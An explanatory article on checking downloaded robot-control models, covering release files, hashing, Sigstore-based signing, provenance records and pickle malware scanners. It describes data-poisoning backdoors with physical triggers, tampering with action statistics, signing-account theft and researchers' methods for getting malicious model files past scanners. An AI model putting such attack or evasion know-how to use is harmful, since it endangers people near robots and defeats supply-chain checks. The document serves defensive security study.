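# Verifying downloaded robot policies: what integrity checks establish and where tampering remains possible

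## What a released robot policy contains and how it reaches a robot

A robot policy is a trained model that turns camera images, readings of the robot's own state and often a written instruction into movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which researchers build on a model already trained on images and text. OpenVLA, SmolVLA, NVIDIA's GR00T and Physical Intelligence's π series are VLAs that anyone can download. The main file in a download is a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights as saved at one point in training. Laboratories and hobbyists usually start from a base checkpoint, a general policy published for further training (fine-tuning). They fine-tune it on recordings of one particular robot and often upload the result. Much of this sharing happens on model hubs, sites such as Hugging Face that host models and datasets.

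Anyone who runs a downloaded policy on a robot arm depends on files that several other people recorded, trained, converted and uploaded. A hash helps check whether those files match the published ones. It is a short value that a program computes from a file, and in practice it changes if any byte of the file changes. A signature also shows that the holder of a named key or account vouched for particular hashes.

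Some model files can run code when a program opens them because they use pickle, Python's format for storing objects. Safetensors, a newer format, holds only numeric arrays and descriptive metadata.

A policy may also behave differently from how its publisher claims. The main worry is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone has trained or built into a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger may be an object on the table, a pose, a pattern in the image or a phrase in the instruction. If the person who trained the backdoor saves the checkpoint as safetensors and signs it, the download passes integrity checks and loads safely, but the robot still misbehaves when the trigger appears.

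### One control step

*LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) describes Hugging Face's open-source robot learning library of the same name as covering the whole path from motor communication to shared datasets. In the loop shown in Hugging Face's *Introduction to Processors*, the program first reads joint positions and camera images from the robot. A preprocessor renames these inputs to match the names used in training, converts the instruction into tokens, moves everything to the graphics card and scales the numbers to the range the network works in. The policy then outputs an action in scaled units. A postprocessor converts the action into physical units, and the program sends it to the motors and repeats the loop.

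The scaling depends on numbers stored outside the network. In an example from Hugging Face's documentation, joint positions between 0 and 180 degrees are scaled to values between −1 and 1. Converting an output of 0.5 back to 135 degrees requires the original range, which is recorded in a file. These recorded ranges are called action statistics. The documentation also mentions limits on robot commands as a step that users may want to add. The example postprocessor only moves the output back to the CPU and converts the units, without applying any limits.

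OpenVLA turns its network's output into movement slightly differently. Its configuration divides each dimension of movement into 256 levels. The network outputs levels, and code in the release converts them to scaled numbers and then to physical values. Here too, the last conversion uses recorded statistics.

Most current policies output a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk. Every LeRobot policy that learns by imitation does this, and the robot carries out one chunk while the computer prepares the next.

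### The files in a release

A release is everything its publisher puts out with the policy. makepluscode's *pick_red_30k*, a SmolVLA fine-tune that an individual account uploaded in the summer of 2026, shows the current LeRobot layout. The weights take up 907 MB. The eight other files total about 33 kB and include the configuration, the training settings, descriptions of the preprocessor and postprocessor, and two files of statistics. LeRobot's *smolvla_base*, the official checkpoint behind such fine-tunes, had an older layout in 2025, without processor files. OpenVLA's main release is larger and, more importantly, also contains Python code.

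| | OpenVLA-7B | SmolVLA base (2025 layout) | SmolVLA fine-tune (2026 layout) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | three safetensors files, about 15 GB | one safetensors file, 907 MB | one safetensors file, 907 MB |
| Configuration | `config.json` and a small generation file | `config.json`, `train_config.json` | `config.json`, `train_config.json` |
| Action statistics | inside `config.json` | no separate file | a 7.54 kB safetensors file for the output, with a twin for the input |
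| Processing of inputs and outputs | tokenizer and preprocessor files | no separate file | two JSON files |
| Model code | three Python files in the release | in the LeRobot library | in the LeRobot library |

The contents of the last row determine what a check of the release can cover. OpenVLA's configuration file points the loading program to classes in the three Python files, and the example in OpenVLA's model card sets `trust_remote_code` to true, which permits the program to run them. Storing the weights as safetensors does not stop code in a separate file from running. The card's installation command also fetches a list of required packages from the main branch of a GitHub repository, so the software around the model can change without any change to the model.

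A LeRobot release avoids this exposure by leaving out the model code. According to Hugging Face's *Adding a Policy*, the code comes either from the library itself or from a separately installed package whose name begins with `lerobot_policy_`. Users therefore have to trust that code separately, because checking every hash in the release does not verify it.

Even the small JSON files help determine which code runs. A processor file lists its steps by name. According to Hugging Face's *Processors*, the loading program finds each step in a registry of known steps or imports it dynamically. It then fills the steps with numbers from the accompanying safetensors files. The user can override the saved settings by passing in others.

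Third-party releases can mix formats. oSYPark's *putdriver*, a 2026 fine-tune in OpenVLA's format, contains Python files and a 269 MB file named `action_head--80000_checkpoint.pt`. Files from the machine-learning library PyTorch customarily end in `.pt` and commonly use pickle. The label "Safetensors" on such a release describes only some of its files.

### From a demonstration to the motors

Suppose someone wants an SO-101 arm, an open design whose parts cost roughly €225, to sort blocks. First, a person demonstrates the task by steering the arm through it while a computer records. According to Cadene and colleagues, a small single-task policy needs as few as 50 demonstrations. The person at the controls can make the arm do anything, place anything in view and write any task description, and all of this goes into the dataset. No earlier version exists to compare the dataset with, so a hash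 taken afterwards can detect later changes but not bad data in the original recording.

LeRobot stores the recording in the standard layout described in Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0*. It puts joint positions and actions in Parquet tables and camera images in MP4 video. Metadata files hold the task descriptions and the boundaries between episodes (an episode is one recorded attempt). One of these files, `stats.json`, holds the mean, spread, minimum and maximum of each quantity. Training uses those statistics for scaling, so someone with write access to the dataset could change that scaling by editing `stats.json` without altering any demonstration.

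Version 3 of the format packs many episodes into each file, where version 2 had one file per episode. This improves speed but makes changes harder to trace. If someone replaces one episode, the hash of the whole file changes, but it does not show which episode is different. The converter from version 2.1 also merges the old files into new ones, so hashes recorded before the conversion no longer match any file.

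In September 2025, Cadene and colleagues counted more than 16,000 openly shared datasets in this format from more than 2,200 contributors. Over half came from SO-100 and SO-101 arms, which are inexpensive arms that people have at home. Contributors had not recorded the type of robot for 2,370 of the datasets, which had been downloaded 711,729 times in total. Datasets that omit the robot's type are unlikely to record who operated it.

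Developers pool such datasets to train base checkpoints. *Lerobot Community Datasets v3*, which follows two earlier collections used for SmolVLA, combines 791 datasets from 235 contributors and 46 types of robot, with about 50,600 episodes. The most prolific account supplied 57 of the datasets. The compilers started with 851 datasets and removed those that made training crash because video files were missing or data types did not match. Where timestamps were slightly off, the software took the nearest frame. These steps are sensible, but they do not check whether a demonstration matches its description. The published explanation also accounts for only 25 to 35 of the 60 datasets that were dropped, and the download command on the collection's page fetches version 1, from a different account. Even if there was no foul play, a later reader cannot fully reconstruct what went into the collection.

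The team that trains the base checkpoint then chooses the data, training code and settings. Any change it makes ends up in the weights, and outsiders have no reference copy to compare them with. This step also has the widest reach. A June 2025 listing of OpenVLA's models showed 318,000 downloads for the base checkpoint and 5,190 for the most popular of its four fine-tunes for LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks.

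Fine-tuning produces a new weights file with a new hash, plus new statistics from the user's own data. The hash of a verified base checkpoint therefore cannot confirm anything about the fine-tuned file. Usually, only a written statement links the two. The upload note for *pick_red_30k*, for example, lists `smolvla_base` as the parent and gives 30,000 training steps, and a later note mentions patches that the training software required. This is more detail than many uploaders provide, but it is still free text, and its accuracy depends on the uploader.

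### Keeping track across versions

*RoboLineage* (2026) presents a system that replaces such sentences with linked records. The system follows a policy through repeated rounds of data collection, training and testing. For each rollout (one run of the robot), it stores hashes of the raw recording, along with the review of the run and the decision to use it or leave it out. Before training, it writes a dataset lock, a fixed list of the chosen episodes with their hashes, the version of the conversion software and the hashes of the robot and task descriptions. After training, a policy record links the hash of the checkpoint to the hash of that lock, the parent policy and the revision of the training code. Someone who holds all these records can trace a checkpoint back to the individual runs behind it.

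The records take little storage, averaging 68 KiB per run compared with 72.6 MiB of raw data. Review takes more effort, and AI models do most of it, with people checking the doubtful cases. On a benchmark of 500 runs in 25 tasks, the automated review matched the experts' decision on how to use the data 96.4% of the time. It let through about four (2.1%) of the 194 runs that the experts had rejected. Working time per batch of 30 runs, including the physical collection, was 54 minutes, compared with 130 minutes for the laboratory's manual routine.

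These results concern record-keeping in cooperative laboratories. The experiments measured review accuracy, labour and the success of the resulting policies, but according to the paper they did not test the contribution of the provenance records and the locks separately. It is unknown how well the records would hold up if someone falsified an entry. Outsiders also cannot repeat the whole audit, because the public package contains selected frames and hashes of the raw recordings, and examining every full-resolution video requires access to private laboratory data. Still, the dataset lock identifies exactly which episodes went into which checkpoint, information that the community datasets lack.

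### Conversion, upload and loading

Between training and publication, someone often converts the policy to another format. Older LeRobot policies stored their scaling statistics among the weights. Hugging Face's migration script extracts these statistics, writes them into separate processor files, removes the corresponding layers from the weights and can propose the result to the hub as a pull request. The person who runs the script may not be the person who trained the policy. The conversion changes the hash of the weights file, although the policy should move the robot exactly as before, so a hash comparison cannot distinguish a legitimate conversion from tampering. To tell them apart, someone has to repeat the conversion from the original or compare the arrays one by one.

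OpenVLA also exists in two layouts, and a user who wants to check the dataset statistics has to know where each one stores them. The version in the training format, published as `openvla-7b-prismatic`, has a folder of checkpoints and a separate file for the statistics. The version that most people download has the statistics inside `config.json`.

A release can also change after upload. OpenVLA's developers changed one of the three Python files months after uploading the weights, saying that it should match their public code. The configuration of `smolvla_base`, whose repository had six contributors, was also updated after the weights were uploaded. Both changes look like routine maintenance. But a name such as `openvla/openvla-7b` refers to whatever the repository holds on the day of the download. Only a commit identifier specifies one exact state of the repository, and LeRobot's loading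 function for processors accepts one as an option. Anyone who can write to the repository can change any file in it, and anyone who controls a mirror or a computer's download folder can change the copy there without affecting the original. In all these cases, the altered file's hash differs from the hash at publication, so the change can be detected if somebody kept the original hash.

When a robot policy is loaded, some of its parts may come from outside the release. The example for running SmolVLA in Cadene and colleagues takes the scaling statistics from the metadata of a training dataset, which is a separate download with its own contributors. Even if all the policy's files are intact, the conversion of its outputs into physical movements then depends on a file outside the release.

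A policy's actions may reach the robot over a network. Cadene and colleagues found that π0, a policy with 3.5 billion parameters, took about 0.2 seconds to make one prediction on a high-end graphics card but did not finish within five seconds on a 2021 MacBook Pro. LeRobot therefore allows the policy to run on a server that sends action chunks to the computer beside the robot. That computer's settings specify the server's address and the checkpoint. Where two chunks overlap, a function chosen by the user merges them. A person with access to the server, the connection or these settings can change what the motors receive without changing the hash of any file in the downloaded release.

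### Four attackers

People in very different positions can tamper with a policy along this chain, so whether a check works depends on which attacker it is meant to stop.

A malicious data contributor controls only some of the demonstrations. The honest developers train on the pooled data, publish the resulting checkpoint and can sign it in good faith. The files are genuine and may be safe to load, but the policy behaves wrongly. Traces of the attack remain in the dataset, though finding them requires having kept the dataset and knowing which episodes to examine.

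A checkpoint publisher trains the policy or assembles the release, and so controls the weights, statistics, configuration and any code. A hash or signature will confirm whatever the publisher uploads as the published version, even if it is malicious. Scanners inspect model files for malicious code, but they can't find a backdoor in the weights because it contains no code. The remaining ways to look for one are to test the policy's behaviour and to check training records, where they exist.

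A file tamperer alters a policy's files after publication, through a stolen account, a mirror or a storage folder. Hashes work best against this attacker because a legitimate original exists to compare against. The user needs to get the original hash from a source the tamperer could not also change, so a hash posted on a page in the same stolen account is not enough.

A runtime attacker can access the server, the network connection, the camera feed or the controller's settings while the system is running. Checking the downloaded files does not protect against this attacker. Placing a trigger object in front of the camera is different, because the object has an effect only if a data contributor or checkpoint publisher has already planted a backdoor that responds to it.

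One person can hold several of these positions. The only contributor to the *pick_red_30k* repository uploaded the fine-tuned weights, wrote the description of how they were made, and can replace both at any time.

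## What hashes, signatures and provenance records establish

A tamperer who controls a download page can also replace the hashes published there. Publishers can therefore sign the hashes, which ties them to a key or account that the tamperer may not control. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has developed a format for this called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that one OMS signature can cover a model's weights, configuration and other files together. The format is not specific to robots, but it suits robot policies because the small files that accompany the weights also affect how the robot moves.

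### Signing a release and checking it

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, hosts the reference tool for OMS. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the publisher puts the finished release in a folder, and the tool computes a hash for every file. It then produces a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash. The tool uses SHA-256 by default and can split very large files into pieces to hash them faster, according to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*.

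The tool then writes this list into a statement in in-toto, a general format for claims about software. Each statement has subjects, which are files identified by their hashes, and a predicate, which contains the claim about them. In a plain model signature, the predicate only identifies the parts of the model.

Next, the publisher signs the statement. The tool puts the statement and signature in an envelope, then stores the envelope in a JSON file called a Sigstore bundle. The bundle also holds what a downloader needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. Because the bundle is a separate file, signing doesn't change the model's files.

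Publishers can sign with an ordinary private key or certificate, but by default the tool uses Sigstore's login-based method. As Sigstore's *Threat Model* explains, the publisher logs in with an account from a provider such as Google or GitHub, and a certificate authority called Fulcio checks the login and issues a short-lived certificate that links a newly generated key to the account. After the publisher signs with that key, the certificate and signature go into Rekor, a public log designed so that nobody can remove old entries unnoticed. Rekor's timestamp lets people confirm later that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. Signing with an ordinary key leaves no entry in this log.

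To verify a download, the tool checks the signature on the list, recomputes the hash of every file and compares the results with the list. A single mismatch makes the check fail. In Red Hat's walkthrough of the tool, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), a signed IBM language model passes verification at first but fails after the user deletes `config.json`, although the weights are intact.

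*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends verifying a model right after download and ideally again just before loading it. The second check can catch changes made to the stored files in between.

The verification tool can also give a wrong result. Sigstore's *Releases* lists a bug, fixed in version 1.0.1, that made the command-line program report success when verification had failed. An automated system that relied on the faulty version could have accepted an altered model.

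### Naming the expected signer

Anyone can open an account with a major login provider and use it to create a valid Sigstore signature, so a downloader has to tell the verification tool which account and provider to expect. Sigstore's *model_signing* has no default for this setting because none would be sensible.

Downloaders should get the expected account name from somewhere other than the download page. An attacker who has replaced the page can put their own account name on it, and a downloader who copies that name will verify the attacker's signature successfully. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* advises publishers to list their signers in a place that only trusted people can edit. Its example is the Python Software Foundation, which publishes a table of the release manager and login provider for each signed version of Python.

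Downloaders also need to decide which Sigstore service to trust, since anyone can set one up. A Sigstore guide recommends getting the service's keys through a separate route. A compromised server could supply the attacker's keys instead of the correct ones.

Ordinary certificates raise the same problem. In the instructions in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, users download the model, its signature and the certificate from NGC, NVIDIA's model catalogue. This check detects changes made to the model in transit or on the user's disk. It might not detect tampering by someone who controls NGC's servers and can replace all three files. A user who kept the certificate from an earlier download could notice the replacement.

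### Files left out of the signature

By default, the tool skips `.git/`, `.github/`, `.gitattributes` and `.gitignore`, which belong to the version-control system and shouldn't affect the model. It stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link (a file that points to another location), unless the user allows links. NVIDIA's instructions allow them.

The publisher can also exclude other files. Excluding a README is usually harmless, but excluding the action statistics would let someone change the robot's movements without invalidating the signature. Since version 1.1.0, the signature has recorded which files the publisher excluded, and the tool can skip them automatically during verification. A downloader who sees only the success message may not know that the statistics were unchecked.

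The same version added an option to ignore files in the folder that are not on the signed list. This is useful if the downloader has added notes, but it could let an unsigned statistics file or Python file through. The downloader has to open the bundle and read the list to know what a successful check covers. Even a complete list does not cover code that the robot's software loads from elsewhere, such as the LeRobot library.

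### Hub hashes and pinned revisions

Without a signature, a downloader can still compare files with the hashes a hub publishes. A match shows that the download is identical to the hub's copy, so this check catches transmission errors and changes on a mirror or disk. But the hub computes its hash from whatever someone uploads, including altered weights from a stolen account. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) notes that hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face give no indication that an uploaded model matches what its developers intended during training, so the downloader has to trust the hub and everyone who can write to the repository.

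Pinning a revision means downloading by commit identifier instead of taking the latest version. In Git, which these repositories use, the identifier is a hash that depends on the files and their history. Later uploads get new identifiers, so a laboratory that pins a tested policy will not receive a different one after an update. Pinning also prevents someone who re-registers an abandoned repository name from adding new files to existing installations.

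Pinning a commit does not make the chosen commit safe. The laboratory still trusts everyone who could write to the repository up to that commit. Unless its software recomputes the Git hashes, it also trusts the hub to deliver the right files for the commit identifier.

Pinning a revision is useful even for a signed model. The signature on an old release remains valid after a newer release fixes a fault, so an attacker could offer the old one and it would pass verification. Specifying the expected revision or hash prevents this.

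### A three-file release

Suppose a laboratory releases a policy as `model.safetensors`, `config.json` and `action_stats.safetensors`. It signs through Sigstore, and a downloader has learned from the laboratory's website which account it signs with. The table shows the result of verification in five situations.

| What happened | Signature on the list | Signer's account | Files compared with the list | Result |
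|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the statistics after signing | valid | expected | statistics differ | fails |
| The laboratory signed only the weights, and someone altered the statistics | valid | expected | weights match, two files are not listed | fails by default, passes if the tool ignores unlisted files |
| An attacker altered the statistics and signed the release under another account | valid | wrong | all match | fails if the downloader named the laboratory's account |
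| An attacker took over the laboratory's signing account | valid | expected | all match | passes |
| A contributor poisoned the training data before signing | valid | expected | all match | passes |

In the first situation, suppose a tamperer raises the upper limit of the joint in the earlier example from 180 to 240 degrees, leaving the lower limit at 0. An output of 0.5 now moves the joint to 180 degrees instead of 135. The hash of the weights is unchanged, so checking the weights alone would miss the tampering. The full check finds that the statistics no longer match. If the tamperer also edits the hash in the signed list, the signature on the list becomes invalid.

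If the laboratory signed only the weights, the default check fails even for an unaltered copy, because the folder also contains two unlisted files. The obvious fix is to tell the tool to ignore unlisted files, but then the altered copy passes too. Signing each of the three files separately would help, but Red Hat points out that users can mix and match separately signed files. Someone could combine this year's weights with last year's statistics, and every signature would be valid even though the laboratory never released that combination.

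If an attacker signs an altered release under another account, the signature still verifies. The downloader can detect the problem only by checking which account signed it, so they need to know the correct account in advance.

An attacker who has only the laboratory's hub password can replace files but can't sign as the laboratory, so verification fails. If they have the login that the laboratory uses for signing, they can pass every check, because Fulcio accepts a valid login from a trusted provider as sufficient proof of identity, according to Sigstore's *Security model*. Sigstore recommends two-factor authentication, but the login protocol provides no way to check whether an account uses it.

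If someone monitors the public log, it can help the laboratory discover the theft, because the attacker's signature creates an entry under the laboratory's name. Sigstore provides a monitoring program, but according to its documentation, the program can search for identities in only one type of log entry, so a model publisher would need to check that it covers their signatures. If the attacker steals an ordinary private key instead, they can sign without creating a log entry.

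In the last situation, the laboratory signs in good faith because it does not know about the poisoned demonstrations. Sigstore's threat model states that a signature does not guarantee that the signed software is good. The signature is still useful if someone later discovers the backdoor, because it identifies the exact files and the account that released them.

### Fine-tuned, quantised and converted copies

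Fine-tuning, conversion and quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits so that the policy runs on a smaller computer) all change the hash of the weights file. The original signature then no longer matches, which is correct because the original publisher has never seen the new files.

CoSAI therefore recommends that whoever makes the new version sign it, and that the new signature link to the source so people can trace where the version came from. CoSAI calls this signature chaining and treats it as the stage after basic signing. At a third stage, publishers would add structured records of how they made the model, and organisations could automatically reject models whose records don't meet their rules.

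If a hobbyist fine-tuned the three-file policy for a different arm, their signed statement would list the new weights, configuration and statistics, along with a hash that identifies the laboratory's release. A downloader could check the hobbyist's signature, use the hash to identify the original release and check the laboratory's signature there. The downloader would then know who vouched for each version, but not whether the hobbyist had started from the laboratory's checkpoint, because anyone can copy a published hash into a statement.

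How much this matters depends on whether other people can repeat the step. Anyone with the signed original can repeat a conversion, and many kinds of quantisation if the settings are public. Repeating a fine-tuning run requires the training data and a suitable computer, and even then small differences in the calculations can produce different weights. Without a cryptographic proof of training, the downloader has to trust the hobbyist's claim that the fine-tuned weights came from the signed original.

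Hubs could also convert models and sign the results themselves, as CoSAI suggests. The downloader would then trust the hub for the conversion and the original publisher for everything before it. But a chain only goes back to the first signed model. If nobody signed the base checkpoint, a signed fine-tune can identify it by hash but can't show that the base model's developers vouched for it.

### Records of how a model was made

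Provenance records contain signed claims about how a model was trained, which a signature on a list of files does not include. In the general form CoSAI gives, a named party states that a model came from a certain process with certain inputs.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a security framework that includes a standard format for provenance records. An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the datasets, base models and software that went into a model. In-toto statements can carry either kind of record, with the model's hash as the subject and the record as the predicate.

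For ordinary software, these records can be hard to fake. Debian's *verification.md* gives an example of a JavaScript package whose certificate lists the repository, the workflow file that published the package and the exact commit. These details come from GitHub's build service, so the package's developer can't simply enter a different commit. Anyone can then look up the source code the service used to build the package.

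A laboratory that trains a robot policy on its own computers writes the provenance record itself, with no independent party to confirm it. A separate part of the model-signing project can generate SLSA records for models on GitHub Actions or Google Cloud, and the cloud service can confirm the training if it takes place there. If the laboratory trains elsewhere and uses the service only to package the finished weights, the service can confirm only the packaging.

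Bills of materials have the same weakness. If a developer trains on 50 extra demonstrations and leaves them off the inventory, the signature on the inventory is still valid. Someone who has the listed datasets can check their hashes, but a match does not show that the developer trained on them, or only on them.

Sigstore describes the model-signing project as letting users check claims for themselves without having to trust the model's trainer. This is true of file hashes, which anyone can recompute, but it is true of claims about training only if other people can repeat the work or an independent party observed it. The linked records in RoboLineage, described earlier, have the same limit. In CoSAI's more modest account, the downloader decides whether to trust the person who makes a claim, and trusts them less if the claim turns out to be false. This gives publishers a reason to be honest,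 but they lose trust only after someone discovers a false claim.

Independent tests can reduce this dependence on the publisher. *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean's proposal for the signing project, describes a company whose quality team runs its own tests on a model and signs the results. The production system refuses to run any model without signatures from the security and quality teams. A robot laboratory could similarly sign the success rates it measures on one exact checkpoint. Users would have to trust the testers, and the results would cover only the situations tested.

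Developers have not settled how these records should relate to the model's signature. If the signature covers the folder's other records, adding a new test result invalidates it. *OMS model signature and other attestations* (ralphbean) therefore argues for signing each record independently. Someone could then delete an inconvenient record without invalidating the model's signature, so downloaders have to require the records they need. *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures* (Bean, 2025) proposed that the tool leave such records out of the model's signature by default. In April 2026 this proposal was still a draft, awaiting a broader decision about excluded files.

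### Signing datasets

Someone can tamper with a policy before training begins by poisoning its training data, so several developers want to sign datasets too. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues named dataset signatures as the next step when they launched version 1.0 of the tool in April 2025, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the same plan. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) proposes a single manifest that could cover models, datasets and related files. Combined with bills of materials, the manifest would let people search for every model trained on a dataset later found to be poisoned.

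This would be particularly useful for pooled robot data. If a contributor to *Lerobot Community Datasets v3* turned out to be malicious, users would want to know which base checkpoints were trained on that contributor's demonstrations and which fine-tunes came from those checkpoints.

The hashing step works on any file, so a contributor could already sign a folder of robot recordings with the existing tool. A downloader could then confirm which account signed the recordings and that nobody had changed them since. But a malicious contributor can also sign poisoned demonstrations. The signature would make it easier to trace the bad data to an account, though the account might not show the contributor's real name.

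The original signatures would not match a pooled dataset, because merging and converting the files changes their contents. Whoever pools the data would need to sign the combined dataset and link it to the signed originals, as publishers of converted models would. Outsiders could check those links only if the originals remained available.

### Who signs models today

NVIDIA has the largest announced model-signing programme. Its paper *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in the NGC catalogue. The CoSAI paper repeats this, but one of its editors works at NVIDIA, so it is not independent confirmation. Users can check individual models, because the catalogue marks signed ones with a badge and provides their signatures. NVIDIA signs models just before publication. CoSAI recommends also signing them at the end of training,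 because an insider could alter a model in between.

IBM's *Signature verification* names the account and login provider that users of its Granite models should expect when they verify a signature, and describes signing as experimental. Google's work with Kaggle appears to be at an earlier stage. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but also calls the work a prototype and an experiment. In this prototype, Kaggle automatically signs each model with the uploader's Kaggle identity. Uploaders have no extra work to do, but anyone who steals an account can sign in its owner's name. None of these sources reports how many users verify the signatures.

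According to ralphbean, as of late 2025 Hugging Face had no feature for signing uploaded models, although the signing project hoped to work with the company on one. Publishers can still sign their models themselves and upload the signatures with them.

There is no known evidence that the developers of OpenVLA, SmolVLA, GR00T or the π series sign the copies that people usually download. NVIDIA's signing announcement covers its models in the NGC catalogue, not the copies of GR00T on Hugging Face. Without a signature, someone who downloads one of these policies can pin the revision and record the hashes, but still has to trust the account that uploaded the files.

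## Tests of malware scanners and safe loaders for model files

Someone who downloads an unsigned policy from an unfamiliar account can still check whether its files are safe to open. The main danger is pickle, which PyTorch's standard functions for saving and loading still use by default, according to its *Serialization semantics*. A research project therefore produces pickle files unless its developers choose another format.

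### Why opening a pickle file can run code

A program only has to copy a file of plain numbers into memory to load it, but pickle has to rebuild almost any Python object, including objects whose classes come from other libraries. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is therefore a small program, whose instructions are carried out one by one by a part of Python called the Pickle Machine. Some instructions create simple values such as numbers and lists. Others import a named function or class from the software on the computer, or call it with arguments stored in the file.

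Ordinary models rely on pickle's ability to call functions during loading. A library can save an array as an instruction to call its own weight-reading function, which fetches the numbers when someone loads the model. But pickle does not restrict which functions a file can call. If the file calls the function that runs operating-system commands, loading the model runs whatever command the file's maker wrote, before the policy makes any predictions and with the same access to the computer as the user's own program. On a computer that controls a robot, that access may include the connection to the motors.

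Security researchers have publicised the problem since 2011. PyTorch still adopted pickle as its official format in 2018 because it is compact and saves complicated objects easily, according to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025).

### Scanners, restricted loaders and safetensors

Most scanners read a pickle file without loading it, list the functions it would call and compare them with a denylist of dangerous ones. A few, such as the research tool ModelTracer, load the file and monitor what it does. A denylist is hard to complete because, as Liu and colleagues point out, many ordinary library functions internally call the few Python functions that run code directly. A file can therefore run code through a library function that isn't on the denylist.

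Hugging Face's scanner combines a denylist with a list of known safe functions and leaves anything on neither list for the user to judge. It flagged some imports as suspicious in a language model made with the flair library, which had more than a million downloads. Kellas and colleagues found the model harmless, but only after reviewing its operations by hand and reading flair's source code, which few users would do for every download.

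PyTorch's weights-only loader allows a short list of functions and classes and refuses everything else. The list includes PyTorch's parameter class and a few standard containers, according to PyTorch's source code. The loader appeared in version 1.13 in November 2022 and became the default in version 2.6.

When a file needs something that is not on the list, loading stops with an error. PyTorch's error message lists two ways to continue, switching the protection off or adding the missing item to the list, and recommends either only if the checkpoint comes from a trusted source. Adding the item is safer, but the file can then call any function the user has added. Developers who know exactly what their files contain can write a stricter loader. For one kind of training checkpoint, NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* describes a loader that accepts only plain containers, numbers and the basic parts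 of PyTorch arrays.

Safetensors avoids the problem by having no instructions for calling functions. Hugging Face released the format in September 2022, and independent auditors have since examined its security.

A release without pickle files is not automatically safe to load, because several other formats fall between pickle and safetensors in risk. Kellas and colleagues list TorchScript and H5 among those that allow executable metadata or callbacks during loading. TensorFlow's SavedModel and the exchange format ONNX permit operations that an attacker could abuse in some settings, though the researchers knew of no real attacks that had used them.

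### How common pickle remains

Kellas and colleagues tracked Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, taking ten measurements over about two years. The last measurement, in March 2025, covered 16,661 repositories, and 44.9% of them contained pickle files. Together, the repositories with pickle files had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, and the number was still rising.

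That figure probably overstates how often people load pickle files. About 1.7 billion of the downloads came from repositories that also offered a safetensors version, and many users may have loaded only that version. Repositories with only pickle files still had more than 400 million downloads a month.

The survey covered models of every kind, identified formats by file extension, and has no separate figure for robot policies. The official OpenVLA and SmolVLA weights are in safetensors, but a fine-tuned copy can reintroduce pickle files, as the `.pt` file in *putdriver* suggests. Kellas and colleagues also found that people had fine-tuned other developers' safetensors language models and uploaded the results with an extra pickle file of training settings.

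The researchers also estimated how often the weights-only loader would refuse a model in common use. They took the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files and traced which functions each file would call, without running it. The download or the trace failed for 74. Of the remaining 1,426, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that needed something outside the default allowlist. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in the last month of the study. Many of the missing items came from major libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers.

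Anyone who wants to use such a model has to extend the allowlist or load the model without the protection. Sometimes a library's maintainers have already made that choice for its users. The flair library turns off the weights-only loader in its own loading function, so its users lose the protection without seeing PyTorch's warning.

### PickleBall and the error rates of existing tools

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to open more models while keeping the safety of an allowlist. It creates a separate allowlist for each library by analysing the library's source code to work out which classes and functions a genuine model of a given type needs. A modified version of pickle then enforces the list during loading. The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library, and developers only have to repeat it when the library changes.

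Some models contain leftovers from training that are not on the list and are not needed to run the model. PickleBall replaces these with inert placeholders and raises an error only if the program later tries to use one.

The researchers compared PickleBall with three other tools on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious models. Earlier scanning projects had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to get past scanners. They counted a benign model as loaded by PickleBall only if it then gave the same result on a test input as it did with ordinary loading.

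| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Benign models rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | reads the file, denylist | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | watches the file load, denylist | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| Weights-only loader | one fixed allowlist | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | one allowlist per library | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

PickleBall loaded 201 (79.8%) of the benign models and blocked every malicious one. ModelScan raised no false alarms according to one sentence in the paper, but 16 according to the results table.

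Both scanners failed because their denylists were incomplete. Five of the nine models that ModelScan missed used functions absent from its list. ModelTracer flags only four kinds of request to the operating system, none of which covers reading or writing files, so it passed models that did harm that way.

The real miss rates could be higher than those in the table. Scanners had originally found nearly all the malicious models, so the test contains few files that scanners tend to miss. The two loaders' perfect scores should also be read with caution, because none of the 84 files was designed to defeat an allowlist. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do something harmful, although they knew of no such attack.

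The rejection rates depend heavily on which libraries were in the sample. The weights-only loader opened every model from 12 of the 16 libraries and none from the other four. Two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO accounted for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures, mostly because their files used inconsistent names for the same classes. None of the libraries was made for robot policies, so the test can't show how often either loader would reject one. PickleBall also required manual edits of roughly 10 to 100 lines to the source code of five libraries.

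### Tests by researchers trying to evade detection

Liu and colleagues searched systematically for gaps in scanners using their analysis framework, PickleCloak. In five widely used machine-learning libraries, they found 22 routes by which loading a model could open a pickle. Existing scanners missed 19 of them completely. The researchers also found 133 library functions that a malicious file could exploit. The best of the four scanners they tested failed to detect 89% of these functions.

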